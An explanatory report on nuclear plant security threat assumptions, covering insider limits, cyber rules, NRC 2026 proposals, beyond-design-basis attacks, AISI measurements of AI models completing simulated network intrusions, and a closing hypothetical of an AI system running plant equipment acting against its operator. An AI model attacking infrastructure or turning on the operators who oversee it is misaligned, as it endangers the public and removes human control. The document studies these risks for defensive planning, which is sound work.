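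A design basis threat has to limit the number of insiders it assumes, because every measure against insiders relies on other employees being honest. There is also a reasonable argument for keeping that number low. A conspirator has to approach colleagues, any of whom may report her, so large conspiracies should be rarer than small ones. The argument is weaker when recruits do not decide independently, for example because they share a cause or the same gang is threatening them all.

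Evidence alone probably does not set the limit on the number of insiders. In explaining the insider provision, the NRC called the threat "very real and significant" but described no statistical study like the one it used for the number of outside attackers, though it may have one in its restricted files. The public record consists of known cases, so it omits insiders whom nobody caught and accomplices whom nobody named. Such a record can justify assuming at least one insider but cannot show that two is too many, so the limit probably depends in large part on feasibility, as it does for aircraft.

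### What the 2026 proposal would change

The NRC's June 2026 proposal would relax several fitness-for-duty rules. Operators could use saliva for drug tests in all circumstances. They could do random tests less often for most workers, though not for those with critical safety or security functions. They would no longer have to audit federally certified laboratories every year or send the NRC an annual report on fatigue. They could also follow alternative limits on working hours during "sequestration events", when staff must stay on site. The commission says the changes draw on experience since 2008 and would still give reasonable assurance of safety and security.

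The effect of giving random drug tests less often depends on the new rate. If a worker's chance of being tested in a year fell from 50 to 25 percent (invented figures), the chance of going three years without a test would rise from about 13 to 42 percent. That would weaken the deterrent to drug use but make little difference to a sober saboteur, whom the tests would not have caught anyway. Keeping the present rate for the most critical jobs is consistent with the IAEA's advice to check people according to their access.

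Under the change for construction workers, the operator of a reactor under construction could escort some workers instead of including them in a fitness-for-duty programme. The plant would then depend less on testing the worker and more on an escort who is honest, attentive and knowledgeable enough to recognize a wrong action. An escort may well notice more than an occasional drug test would reveal, if the escort doesn't have too many people to watch.

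The proposal also covers the access authorization rules, which would be among the few protections left at a plant that no longer needed armed guards because it had no achievable target sets. If an operator replaced its own guards with police, the NRC would have to revisit its reasons for leaving police officers out of the insider threat, because officers who defend a plant every day need much the same access and knowledge as guards do.

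## Cyber attackers and the limits of a threat description

Insiders are dangerous because their jobs give them access. Someone who breaks into a plant's computers may gain some of the same access without working there or even entering the country. The US DBT has covered such attackers since 2007, but the only words about them in its public text are "A cyber attack".

### How cyber attack entered the DBT

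The 2005 draft of the rule only implied that attackers might use computers. One commenter asked for independent experts to assess the weaknesses of every kind of computer at a plant, and for a protocol to detect an attack quickly and recover the most important functions. The NRC agreed to name cyber attack in the final DBT, as a threat from both outsiders and insiders, but left the protective measures to a separate rule. It cited the forecast in a 2003 national strategy that attacks would become more frequent and more capable.

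Existing operators had nothing new to do at first. The NRC had already ordered them in February 2002 to deal with weaknesses in their computers, and they had since received a method for assessing themselves.

In its notice, the NRC explained the three words by listing what an attack might do: change or destroy data and programs, lock people out of systems, or stop computers and the equipment they control. None of these effects indicates how skilled the attacker is.

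### What operators have to do

The separate rule, 10 CFR 73.54, followed in 2009. According to the eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, operators must protect the computers and networks used for a plant's safety, security and emergency functions, as well as any supporting system whose compromise would harm one of those functions. Regulatory Guide 5.71, which the NRC issued in 2010 and revised in 2023, describes one acceptable way to comply. Operators can instead follow an industry guide that the NRC has approved.

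The operator starts by identifying its critical digital assets, the computers and digital devices whose compromise could harm those functions. At Tarvonia's plant, the controller of a cooling pump is an obvious example. The laptop a technician uses to update the controller is easier to overlook, but a fault in the laptop could spread to the pump. The computer that checks badges at the gate is also a critical digital asset because it performs a security function.

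The NRC and the industry have disagreed about how far this list should extend. In October 2010 the commissioners decided that the rule also covers turbines and other equipment outside the reactor systems if they are connected to radiological safety. In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) asked the NRC to limit the rule mainly to assets that could directly cause core damage or sabotage of spent fuel. The NRC refused in *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*. The 2023 revision of the guide, which the agency announced in *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors*, refers operators to industry advice on identifying critical assets, including those in the turbine systems.

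The operator then sorts its computers into defensive levels. The guide has five, according to Open Security Architecture's *10 CFR 73.54 Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks*. The operator puts the most important assets in the best-protected level and restricts what can enter from the others. Tarvonia's plant might install a device whose hardware can send data only outwards. Office staff could then read the reactor's temperature, but nobody could use the office network to send a command back.

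Finally, the operator applies controls to each asset, such as limits on who can log in and checks on portable drives. It must also be able to detect an attack that gets through, limit the harm, fix the weakness and restore the system. The NRC approves the overall plan, and its inspectors periodically check the detailed procedures.

The rule requires protection against cyber attacks "up to and including the design basis threat" described in 10 CFR 73.1. But that section gives no upper limit for such attacks, listing only "a cyber attack".

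### Why there is no number

The NRC's restricted documents specify details of armed attackers such as their weapons, and the agency has explained how it derived the number of people. The public record contains no cyber equivalent of a number of attackers or a weight of explosive, though one may exist in secret. The NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) mentions a 2003 order that requires operators to address further characteristics of cyber attacks, which the agency keeps out of the public rules because they are sensitive. Setting a secret limit would still require deciding what to count.

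Counting people works for an armed attack because each extra attacker has to be recruited, trained and armed. A program costs almost nothing to copy. Suppose a gang spends $1 million developing a tool and $10,000 adapting it to each plant (invented figures). The cost per plant for n plants is then

$1,000,000 ÷ n + $10,000

Attacking one plant costs the gang $1.01 million, while attacking fifty costs it $30,000 per plant. An armed group would need roughly fifty times as many people to attack fifty plants at once as to attack one.

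An attacker can also use one software flaw against many targets. If ten plants use the same controller, a single undiscovered mistake in its software exposes all ten, however far apart they are. Within one plant, the mistake exposes both cooling pumps if they use that controller. An operator can buy the second pump's controller from another manufacturer, but the two controllers may still contain the same component from a third company.

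Skill is hard to measure because attackers can buy it. If Tarvonia's Highland Front bought a tool from the Lantern ring, the police might not notice, since the two groups would never have to meet.

Attackers may also compromise equipment before it reaches the plant. In its March 2026 guide for newer reactors, the NRC gives the example of a technician who unknowingly uses a compromised digital instrument to calibrate an analogue safety device, which has no software of its own, and so sets the device wrongly. A count of the people attacking the plant would not include the person who compromised the instrument, possibly years earlier and in another country.

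### Stuxnet

The best-known cyber attack on a nuclear site is Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010. It damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Natanz in Iran by running them at harmful speeds while the operators saw normal readings. The plant's control computers were not connected to the internet, but the program could spread on portable drives. Outside experts generally attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

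Iran has not published what its security planners assumed. The plant's design suggests that they relied on isolation to keep attackers out and on staff to notice malfunctions on their screens. Stuxnet defeated both protections. The planners apparently had not prepared for an attacker with the money and patience to write software for one particular set of machines.

NEI's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants* describes American plants as "well protected from attacks like Stuxnet" because operators strictly control thumb drives, disks and laptops. They authorize each for a specific task, limit its movement from less secure to more secure equipment, and scan it for viruses. These are sensible measures against the way Stuxnet travelled, but they are weaker evidence of protection against an attacker with similar resources who chose another way in. Virus scanners are also best at finding known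 malware, which Stuxnet was not when it reached Natanz.

### Could a DBT describe a cyber attacker?

The IAEA's model form sets no upper limit on the tools attackers could develop themselves, though a regulator could try to write a firmer limit. The independent assessment that the commenter on the draft rule asked for would help a regulator learn more about the plants' weaknesses, but it would not set a limit on the attacker's capabilities.

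The nearest equivalent to a number of attackers may be an amount of work, such as five experts for a year, or about 10,000 hours. An operator could test its defences by hiring such a team. However, one team might find a serious flaw on its first day while an equally good one finds nothing all year. Attackers also get more done in an hour as tools improve, so the same number of hours would describe a stronger attacker each year.

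The DBT could instead state how many undiscovered flaws the attacker knows about. If the number were two, the operator would have to arrange its systems so that no two flaws were enough to reach a critical asset. An engineer could check this on paper. The requirement resembles the rule that n people can guard against at most n − 1 disloyal colleagues. The number would be hard to justify, because nobody can count flaws that only attackers know about.

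A third option is to state where the attacker starts, for example in control of one office computer and one supplier's laptop. This is much easier to check because the operator has a list of its own computers. But it describes access to the plant without specifying the attacker's skill.

Limiting the DBT by the attacker's identity looks simpler, and the NRC seems to do this to some extent. Its 2026 proposal refers to the DBT's "focus on threats posed by non-state actors", whereas in 2007 it said that the DBT does not focus on attackers' identity or sponsors. Distinguishing state from non-state attackers is useful for physical attacks, since few private groups have bombers or missiles. It is less useful for cyber attacks, because a criminal who obtains a copy of a government's tool gets much of its power without a government's budget. The criminal still has to know how to use the tool, which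 may stop working once the manufacturer fixes the flaw it exploits.

### Starting from the damage

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. It assumes that a determined attacker will get into the network, so engineers do not have to estimate how likely that is. They first choose the few outcomes that the organization could not tolerate. For each one, they trace the equipment, people and suppliers involved, and work out what an attacker would have to know and control to cause it. They then change the design to prevent the outcome, preferably with something that no software can override.

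Suppose a computer at Tarvonia's plant controls a valve in a cooling pipe. An analyst who starts from the threat asks whether the Lantern ring could reach that computer. One who starts from the damage assumes that the ring already controls it and has ordered the valve to close. If a metal stop always keeps the valve at least one-third open, and that allows enough flow to cool the fuel, the order does no serious harm, no matter how capable the attacker is.

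American regulators now use a version of this idea for newer reactors. An operator licensed under the new framework can choose 10 CFR 73.110 instead of the 2009 rule. The eCFR's *Technology-inclusive requirements for protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks* requires the operator to guard against two consequences: damage to the functions that prevent a release of radioactive material above a dose limit, and damage to the computers that the plant's physical security depends on.

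The NRC recommends analysing these consequences in three tiers, and continuing only until the operator has shown that a cyber attack could not cause them:

- **The facility.** Could an attack through the computers lead to such an accident, or help intruders get in, given how the plant is built?
- **Its functions.** If so, which functions would the attacker have to disrupt?
- **Its systems.** Which computers perform those functions, and what technical steps would an attack on them need?

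A reactor that stays cool without any computer might need little accident analysis beyond the first tier. The attacker's skill hardly matters at that tier, but it matters more at the third, where the operator has to judge whether somebody could carry out a sequence of technical steps. The analysis therefore still depends partly on the DBT, and 10 CFR 73.110 still requires protection only up to the level of the DBT.

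The method also requires the engineers to identify everything that could cause the damage. The metal stop works only if it is the right size, and a technician may have measured it with a compromised instrument. For this reason the NRC warns that analogue and passive features remove cyber risk only if nobody relies on digital equipment to develop or maintain them.

Physical security is harder to treat this way. An engineer can fit a stop to a valve, but a network of alarms and cameras has no obvious mechanical substitute. If attackers silence both of Tarvonia's outer sensors before ten armed people arrive, the plant's system effectiveness falls to zero. Designing for an intruder who already controls the alarms would mean paying for patrols or separately wired alarms.

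A consequence-based analysis also ignores harm that falls short of the chosen consequence. Under the NRC's guidance, an attack that makes a safety system shut the reactor down properly, without radiological sabotage, does not count as an adverse impact, but attackers who wanted to black out a region could consider the shutdown a success.

### How quickly a cyber limit would age

The damage-based approach offers little guidance for an existing plant with hundreds of digital devices and no money to redesign them all. Such a plant still depends on an estimate of what attackers can do, and AI is making that estimate harder to keep current.

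The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026. For the study, researchers gave models self-contained tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. They timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long an expert would take, that it completes with an 80 percent success rate. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

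In February 2026 AISI estimated that the longest time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Lyptus Research tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

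The growth between two reviews of a DBT is

growth = 2^(months between reviews ÷ doubling time in months)

The table applies this to the IAEA's example of a review every 12 to 18 months.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.8 times |
| Lyptus Research | 5.7 months | 4.3 times | 8.9 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 14 times |

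If officials allowed for tenfold growth in task length, that margin would last about 16 months at the fastest of these rates. American operators currently review their cyber programmes every 24 months, and at the same rate task length would grow about 34-fold between reviews.

Even the fastest rate may be too slow, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since done much better than it predicted. AISI does not yet know whether they belong to a new, faster trend. The two models completed nearly all of the longest tasks, so the tests can no longer measure them well. However, only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI warns that its curve is not a forecast.

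Task length measures how much work a model can do alone, but success also depends on the defences, so these figures do not mean that an attacker becomes six or fourteen times as likely to succeed against a plant. If an attack needs ten steps and the attacker has an 80 percent chance of completing each, the chance of completing all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. Raising the chance at each step to 95 percent raises the overall chance to about 60 percent. But if one step requires sending a command inwards through a device that carries data only outwards, the chance of success by that route stays at zero.

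AISI's more realistic tests leave the same gap. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. These networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. AISI says its results do not show how models would perform against defended systems in the real world.

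The results are still relevant to a DBT, because they suggest that skill is becoming easier to obtain. Tarvonia's form lists only standard software for the Highland Front, which has no programmers. If the Front could get expert help from an AI model, the officials would have to credit its armed attackers with some of the abilities they had reserved for the Lantern ring. Companies currently restrict access to some of the most capable models, but AISI expects that access may spread.

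Reviewing the DBT whenever a company releases a new model would help only partly, because abilities can improve sharply without a new release. The version of Mythos Preview that completed both simulations was an update of one AISI had already tested.

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems, and AISI reports that some have made significant advances. A nuclear operator may benefit more slowly than most because it has to evaluate each change to a critical asset before making it. Without that evaluation, a fix could disable a safety system.

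### The cyber provisions of the 2026 proposal

The NRC's June 2026 proposal would keep the three words in the DBT but change what operators do about them. The accompanying revision of Regulatory Guide 5.71 would cut about 19 percent of its controls, to concentrate on safety and security instead of general "cybersecurity hygiene". Operators could also take credit for good practices that the guide does not list. Dropping controls that protect nothing important would free staff for more useful work. However, attackers often get in through ordinary lapses, so the effect depends on which controls the NRC removes.

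New applicants under the older licensing rules could choose the consequence-based 10 CFR 73.110. This would give them a programme limited by the harm an attack could do, which is close to what the industry requested in 2014. Unlike the industry's request, the rule would require them to analyse indirect routes to that harm, such as the compromised calibration instrument.

The NRC would also abolish its separate system for reporting cyber attacks. Operators have never filed a report under it, using the general procedures for safety and security events instead. Removing it would do little harm, but a regulator that wanted evidence for a cyber limit would have to pick the relevant cases out of the general reports.

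Operators would also review cyber security separately from physical security, and a risk-based schedule would replace the fixed 24-month interval for reviewing the physical programme. Reviews could become more frequent if operators treated the growth of AI as a risk, or less frequent if they looked only at their own uneventful records.

Finally, the proposal would let operators view Safeguards Information, the protected details of plant security, on networked computers. They must now keep it on standalone machines. The information would stay on a central system with federal security controls, and users would see it through a virtual desktop. The NRC argues that the present rules are a burden, especially for companies designing new reactors, and do not fit a DBT focused on non-state attackers. But the change would make some of the information attackers would most want accessible over a network,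 and its safety depends on how capable those non-state attackers become.

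## What happens when the threat exceeds the line

Some attackers who could threaten a plant are outside its DBT. When a commenter complained that the 2007 rule did not protect against all conceivable attacks, the NRC replied that it was not meant to, because there is "no theoretical limit to what attack scenarios can be conceived". Operators do not have to defeat attackers outside the DBT, but someone still has to deal with them or the damage they do. Regulators have tried four responses: leaving the attacker to the state, making operators prepare for severe damage whatever its cause, requiring new reactors to withstand an airliner crash, and relaxing protection where a reactor could release very little radioactive material.

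### Leaving the attacker to the state

The IAEA expects the state to cover attackers above the DBT in its own contingency plan and to coordinate that plan with the operator's. The plant's fences and guards will still help, but the state should not rely on them alone. Emergency planners should also use the threat assessment when they decide which releases to prepare for, so that they are ready for the consequences if an attack succeeds.

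In the United States, air attack is the clearest example. The NRC relies on the aviation authorities to keep hijackers off aircraft or out of the cockpit, and on the military to intercept a hijacked plane. Its reasons in 2007 for not putting air-defence missiles at plants included the time a company would need to confirm that an aircraft was hostile and get permission to fire, and the risk that a missile could hurt people nearby. By then the NRC had rehearsed an imminent air attack with every operator, and in March 2006 it held a tabletop exercise with the FBI, the military and the Department of Homeland Security to clarify who would do what.

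Airport staff can stop a hijacker far from a reactor, but in a ground attack the state's forces usually have to reach the plant. Suppose the nearest soldiers are 40 minutes from Tarvonia's plant. On the route analysed earlier, the attackers finish 11 minutes after they start on the outer fence, so soldiers who leave at the first alarm arrive 29 minutes late. They can help only if they are warned at least 29 minutes before the attack begins, or if the guards hold out at least 29 minutes longer against a force stronger than the one they trained to defeat.

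The IAEA wants authorities to share threat information with operators, especially when the threat changes too fast for a new assessment. It also wants operators to report anything they hear informally. Both measures are meant to make a warning more likely, but a surprise attack may still come without one. Leaving such an attacker to the state therefore works only if outside help arrives in time and is strong enough to win.

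### Zaporizhzhia

On 4 March 2022 the Russian army captured the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, the largest nuclear plant in Europe. The fighting set a training building on fire. No regulator could reasonably expect a company's guards to defeat an army, and since 1967 American rules have exempted operators from designing against attacks by enemy states. Under the IAEA's division of duties, the Ukrainian state was responsible for stopping this attack.

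The division of duties assumes that the state controls the territory around the plant and is stronger than the attacker. Neither has been true at Zaporizhzhia since the capture. The soldiers who now guard the plant belong to the army that attacked it. A higher DBT would not have prevented the capture, because an operator with twice as many guards would also have lost.

The plant has nevertheless avoided a major release, and the long shutdown of its reactors has helped more than any success against attackers. The reactors stopped generating power in September 2022. An hour after shutdown, a reactor's fuel still produces about 1 percent of its full heat, but after three years it produces less than a hundredth of that. Staff therefore have much longer to restore cooling than they would at a plant that had just shut down.

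Fighting has repeatedly cut all outside power to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The tenth outage began on 23 September 2025 and lasted a month, during which emergency diesel generators ran the cooling pumps. The IAEA, which has kept experts at the plant since September 2022, helped arrange local ceasefires so that crews could repair the power lines.

Surviving generators, staff who kept working under occupation, outside repair crews and old, cooler fuel all helped. It also helped that the occupiers have not deliberately caused a release, which they probably could. Zaporizhzhia is therefore encouraging evidence about how a plant can fare in a war, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if an attacker controlled a plant and wanted to cause a disaster.

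### Chornobyl and drones

On 14 February 2025 a drone with an explosive warhead hit the New Safe Confinement at Chornobyl, the steel arch over the reactor that exploded in 1986. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Radiation levels outside did not rise, but the insulation in the roof smouldered for about three weeks, and firefighters had to cut hundreds of openings in the outer skin to reach it. After an inspection, the IAEA said in December 2025 that the arch had lost its main safety functions, including its ability to confine radioactive material, although the load-bearing structure had no permanent damage.

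Unlike Zaporizhzhia, this site was under Ukrainian control. Ukraine was at war, expected air attacks and had air defences, but one drone still got through. The harm was limited because an older concrete shelter still covered the ruined reactor beneath the arch and the fuel had been decaying for almost 39 years. A working reactor has much hotter fuel, but also a much stronger containment than the arch.

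Fences and doors usually delay attackers so that guards can reach them in time, but they do not delay a drone that flies over them. If a sensor detects a drone 5 kilometres away and it flies at 150 kilometres an hour (invented figures), it arrives in two minutes. Tarvonia's guards need seven minutes to reach the cooling equipment, and once there they could do little about a drone.

The IAEA's model form has no entry for drones, or for the missiles and directed energy weapons that the same guide tells states to consider. Its suggested weapons are guns and knives, although a state can add others. The public text of the American DBT does not mention aircraft of any size.

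The NRC left aircraft out of the DBT on the grounds that stopping one takes military weapons. That is convincing for an airliner but less so for a small drone, which a defender might bring down with a net or a radio jammer. The main obstacle to stopping small drones is legal, since American law treats drones as aircraft and reserves most powers to disable them for public authorities. If guards at nuclear plants had those powers, the NRC could reasonably expect them to stop some drones and, by its own criterion, could add those drones to the DBT. The state would still be responsible for stopping larger or faster ones.

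### Planning for the damage

In February 2002, five months after the attacks on New York and Washington, the NRC ordered operators to plan for a wide range of threats, including an aircraft impact. It then studied a limited number of plants in detail and concluded that an aircraft attack was unlikely to both damage the core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health, and that staff would have time to act even if a release occurred.

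A low chance of both core damage and such a release is good news for people living nearby, but the chance of core damage could still be fairly high. If an impact had a 1 in 5 chance of damaging the core, and damage had a 1 in 10 chance of leading to such a release, the chance of both would be 1 in 50.

The studies also found room for improvement, and in June 2006 the NRC ordered further measures against the loss of large areas of a plant to fire or explosion. The planner starts from the damage, as in some cyber methods, by assuming that part of the plant is gone, and then works out how to keep the fuel cool with what is left. The planner doesn't have to assume a limit on the attacker, but must still assume one on the damage, because no plan would work if the fire or explosion destroyed everything.

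In 2019 the NRC created 10 CFR 50.155, which also contains duties it had ordered after Fukushima. In eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*, both sets of duties aim to maintain or restore core cooling, spent fuel cooling and containment, but they differ in what the operator must have ready.

| | Natural disasters | Explosions or fire |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed loss | All alternating-current power, plus normal access to the plant's cooling water or equivalent | Large areas of the plant |
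| Outside help | The operator must plan to obtain and use it for as long as necessary | Not mentioned |
| Capacity of equipment | Enough to do the job | No explicit requirement |
| Protection of equipment | Reasonable protection from natural events as severe as those in the plant's design basis | No explicit requirement |
| Staff training | Required | Required |

The same portable pump may well serve both purposes, and operators may have to meet further conditions under their security plans. But the rule requires them to protect the pump only from floods and earthquakes, not from attackers. Storing a spare pump out of the water's path protects it from a flood, but an attacker can still find out where it is and destroy it first.

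Attackers may also still be at the site when the repair crew sets out. Suppose Tarvonia's fuel will be damaged five hours after cooling stops, and a crew needs two hours to connect a portable pump. Guards, police or soldiers then have three hours to make the site safe enough for the crew to start. That is far easier than arriving within 11 minutes, which is the main benefit of this kind of planning. The plan still depends on outside help unless the plant's own guards can regain control.

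The plan also depends on honest staff. The people trained to connect the pump know what would stop it from working, and one of them could disable it weeks before an attack. Operators may change their arrangements without the NRC's approval, as long as they keep a record and first show that they will still meet the rule. This makes it easier for honest operators to improve the plan, but it also means that a change might take effect before any outsider has checked it.

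An NRC proposal of July 2026 could affect how regulators think about such events. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026), it would define "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" in the agency's rules, so that safety assessments concentrate on "credible, realistic risks". The president's order behind the proposal calls for thresholds backed by data. New definitions would not by themselves abolish the measures for fire and explosions, and clearer terms could help designers of unfamiliar reactors.

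But data are a poor guide to an attack that nobody has tried. If planners had to show that a cause was credible before preparing for the damage, they would lose much of the advantage of starting from the damage.

### Designing for an airliner

Since 2009 a separate rule has made designers of new American reactors consider the aircraft that the DBT leaves out. It does not require existing plants to do so. The rule, in eCFR's *Aircraft impact assessment*, requires applicants to assess what a large aircraft would do to their particular design. They must then include features that, in the words of the Code of Federal Regulations, work "with reduced use of operator actions" and achieve two results:

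- The core stays cooled, or the containment stays intact.
- The spent fuel stays cooled, or its pool stays intact.

The specified aircraft is a large airliner of the kind used for long flights in the United States, with a typical load of fuel. Its speed and angle must reflect what both experienced and inexperienced pilots could manage at low altitude. Designers still work with an upper limit because they know roughly how much the aircraft weighs and how much fuel it carries. Both are much easier to establish than how clever the hijackers are.

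A thick wall works without warning of an attack and doesn't depend on people who could be bribed, but it has to survive the impact, and so does enough equipment behind it. A design can meet the first requirement even if the core loses its cooling, provided the containment stays intact. Since containment cannot hold back every release for long, someone would still have to restore cooling fairly soon, using equipment that still worked.

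The aircraft rule may not last much longer. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to put expiry dates on certain regulations. The NRC (2026) first tried to add one to this rule in December 2025, through a fast procedure for changes that attract no significant objections. It received objections and issued a second version on 8 April 2026. The rule will now expire on 8 April 2027 unless the NRC asks the public about the rule's costs and benefits and then extends it by up to five years, according to ANS's *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule*.

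The law firm Morgan Lewis summarizes the NRC's reasons in *NRC Moves to Again Sunset Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule* (2026). The agency says that the rule is not necessary for adequate protection, and that its costs and the constraints it puts on designers outweigh the safety benefit. It adds that its siting rules and 10 CFR 50.155 would still require applicants to address aircraft where necessary.

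The point about cost may be right, particularly for a small reactor with little to release. The other rules are a weaker substitute for the aircraft rule, however. The siting rules can keep a reactor away from a busy airport, but a hijacker can fly to any site. The measures for fire and explosions cover what staff do after an impact, whereas the aircraft rule requires a building that depends less on their actions. Without that rule, a new plant could comply by relying more on people and portable equipment, which are what an attack is most likely to make unavailable.

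### Making the possible harm smaller

If a reactor could not release enough radioactive material to hurt anyone, it would matter much less who attacked it. Companies developing small reactors have a strong financial reason to make this argument. If a guard force costs $5 million a year, a 1,000-megawatt plant that runs 90 percent of the time spends about 63 cents on guards per megawatt-hour. The same guards at a 5-megawatt reactor that runs as often would cost about $127 per megawatt-hour, which could easily be more than the electricity is worth.

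On 25 March 2026 the NRC affirmed Part 53, an optional licensing route for new reactors of all kinds. Security planning under Part 53 draws heavily on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood and consequences of different chains of failures. In the older licensing routes, such assessments mostly supplement fixed requirements, according to the lawyer Tison Campbell (2026) in *Navigating Nuclear*. He thinks the NRC could offer Part 53's approach to security under the older routes too.

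Such an assessment's analysis of consequences also applies to attacks. The fuel behaves the same way after both cooling pumps stop, whether they broke down or somebody broke them, so the analysis can show which losses would be harmless. Its probabilities do not apply, because an attacker can make two unlikely failures happen together. An operator could therefore use the assessment to show that an attack would do little harm, but not that one would rarely succeed.

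The NRC's proposed Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks, goes further. According to the National Law Review, a reactor must meet two main conditions to qualify. An accident must not give someone at the site boundary a dose above 1 rem, roughly what an American receives from natural sources in three years. The reactor must also contain no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium, compared with around 100 in many large reactors. Designers should address security risks through the reactor's design where possible, and the NRC would not define an emergency planning zone around the site.

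The dose limit refers to accidents, and an attack might release more. A simple formula shows why:

dose at the boundary = radioactive material in the reactor × fraction released × dose per unit released

Suppose the worst accident considered releases 0.1 percent of the material and gives a dose of 0.5 rem, comfortably within the limit. If attackers with explosives could release 1 percent in the same conditions, the dose would be 5 rem. Only the first term is independent of the attacker once the reactor is running. (The 10-tonne limit does not fix even that term exactly, because the radioactivity of fuel depends on how hard and how long the reactor has used it.)

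The result therefore depends heavily on which accident the applicant analyzes. Part 57 would allow a "maximum hypothetical accident", a deliberately pessimistic case meant to cover all the others. If that case assumed that everything able to escape did escape, and the dose was still below 1 rem, no attacker could push the dose above 1 rem. The applicant could instead use a "maximum credible accident", which leaves out physically unrealistic or excessively cautious assumptions. The applicant might then leave out the simultaneous failure of two separate barriers as excessively cautious, even though a competent saboteur would try to cause it.

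An applicant could address this by analysing deliberate damage separately, and the NRC could require it. Without that analysis, the same mistaken calculation might justify both a smaller guard force and the absence of an emergency zone, and the two protections would then fail together. Help could also be far away, since the NRC envisages these reactors in remote communities and disaster areas. A limit on releases does not prevent theft, which is worth considering when a reactor is small enough to transport with its fuel inside.

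This response relies least on guards, soldiers and repair crews, provided that the physical limit on release is real, which somebody has to check. The NRC has separately finalized a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences reuse tests and analyses from reactor projects run by the Departments of Energy and Defense. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight, partly because some of the military data might be classified. They also pointed to differences in acceptable risk and containment practices.

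The NRC answered that it would still review every application independently and hold applicants to the same requirements as before. Reusing a sound test is sensible, since repeating it might teach nothing new, but a reviewer has to notice that a test showing how fuel behaves in an accident does not necessarily show how it behaves after an explosion. At a congressional hearing in May, NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell said that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts.

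## An AI system inside the plant's control as the adversary

Every attacker considered so far has been a person, or a program that people wrote to attack a plant. A capable AI system that ran some of a plant's equipment and acted against the operator would be different, because the operator would have installed it. Such an attacker is hypothetical. There is no public record of a hostile AI controlling any part of a nuclear plant, and plants have given AI control of very little.

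### AI in nuclear plants today

Most AI in nuclear plants gives advice, searches documents or monitors equipment. At Diablo Canyon in California, for example, staff use an AI tool to search the plant's technical records. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (September 2024), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found limited experience with AI in safety and security work, but a good deal of research into possible uses. Their examples include cameras that detect fires, software that looks for unnecessary turbine maintenance, and an assistant that advises control room staff.

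The regulators sort these uses by how much harm a failure could do and how much the system does without people. As AI takes on more, there is less time to check its work. An engineer can review an AI-drafted maintenance schedule before anyone follows it. If an AI adjusts the controls directly, there may be no time for a review, so either the AI has to work properly or something more robust has to limit the damage when it doesn't.

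The regulators are cautious about that second kind of use. They state that no current method can calculate how likely an AI component is to fail, and that most AI systems would be too complex for testing alone to give any significant assurance of safety. They suggest surrounding AI with simpler, conventional equipment that keeps its outputs within a safe range. They say the consequences of failure may be so severe for some uses that AI would be very hard to justify. These are principles, not requirements, and they mainly concern faults and outsiders who tamper with a system, for instance through its training data.

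The NRC has since proposed to allow more autonomy at small reactors. *Proposed Part 57*, the agency's summary of its planned rules for microreactors and similar low-risk designs, lists remote and autonomous operation among the features applicants could include. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. The NRC also asked the public specific questions about remote and autonomous operation, according to the National Law Review. A presidential order requires the final rule by 23 November 2026.

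"Autonomous" need not mean AI, since a program that follows fixed rules can run simple equipment for years without help. The three regulators call that automation and reserve "autonomy" for systems that can respond to situations nobody anticipated or programmed them to handle. An applicant under Part 57 could probably propose either kind of system.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposal, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), calls a plant "operator-independent" if its design shows that no one has to act to keep the dose from an accident within the limit. The commission would not examine such a plant's operators individually, but they would still need a way to shut the reactor down immediately by hand.

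This definition covers what happens when operators do nothing. A hostile controller could give harmful commands, and a reactor that stays safe without operator action might still be vulnerable to them. The NRC recognizes this difference elsewhere in the proposal, where a human factors requirement also applies if "a credible operator or maintenance error" could push the dose above the limit. The difference would not matter if an applicant had shown that the dose would stay within the limit even if all the radioactive material that could escape did so.

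### Putting an AI system through the DBT method

Suppose Tarvonia's operator wants an AI system to run its plant's cooling pumps and turbine. The system is a general-purpose model that can read procedures, write software and talk to staff, and two people would supervise it. The officials who wrote the plant's DBT must decide whether to add the system to it as a potential adversary.

The officials begin with screening, where they must judge a potential attacker as if the existing defences were not there. The AI runs the pumps, so it can stop them, though the officials know of no reason why it would. The IAEA urges caution about excluding a highly capable group merely because it has no apparent motive, so the officials keep the AI under consideration, as they did the Lantern ring.

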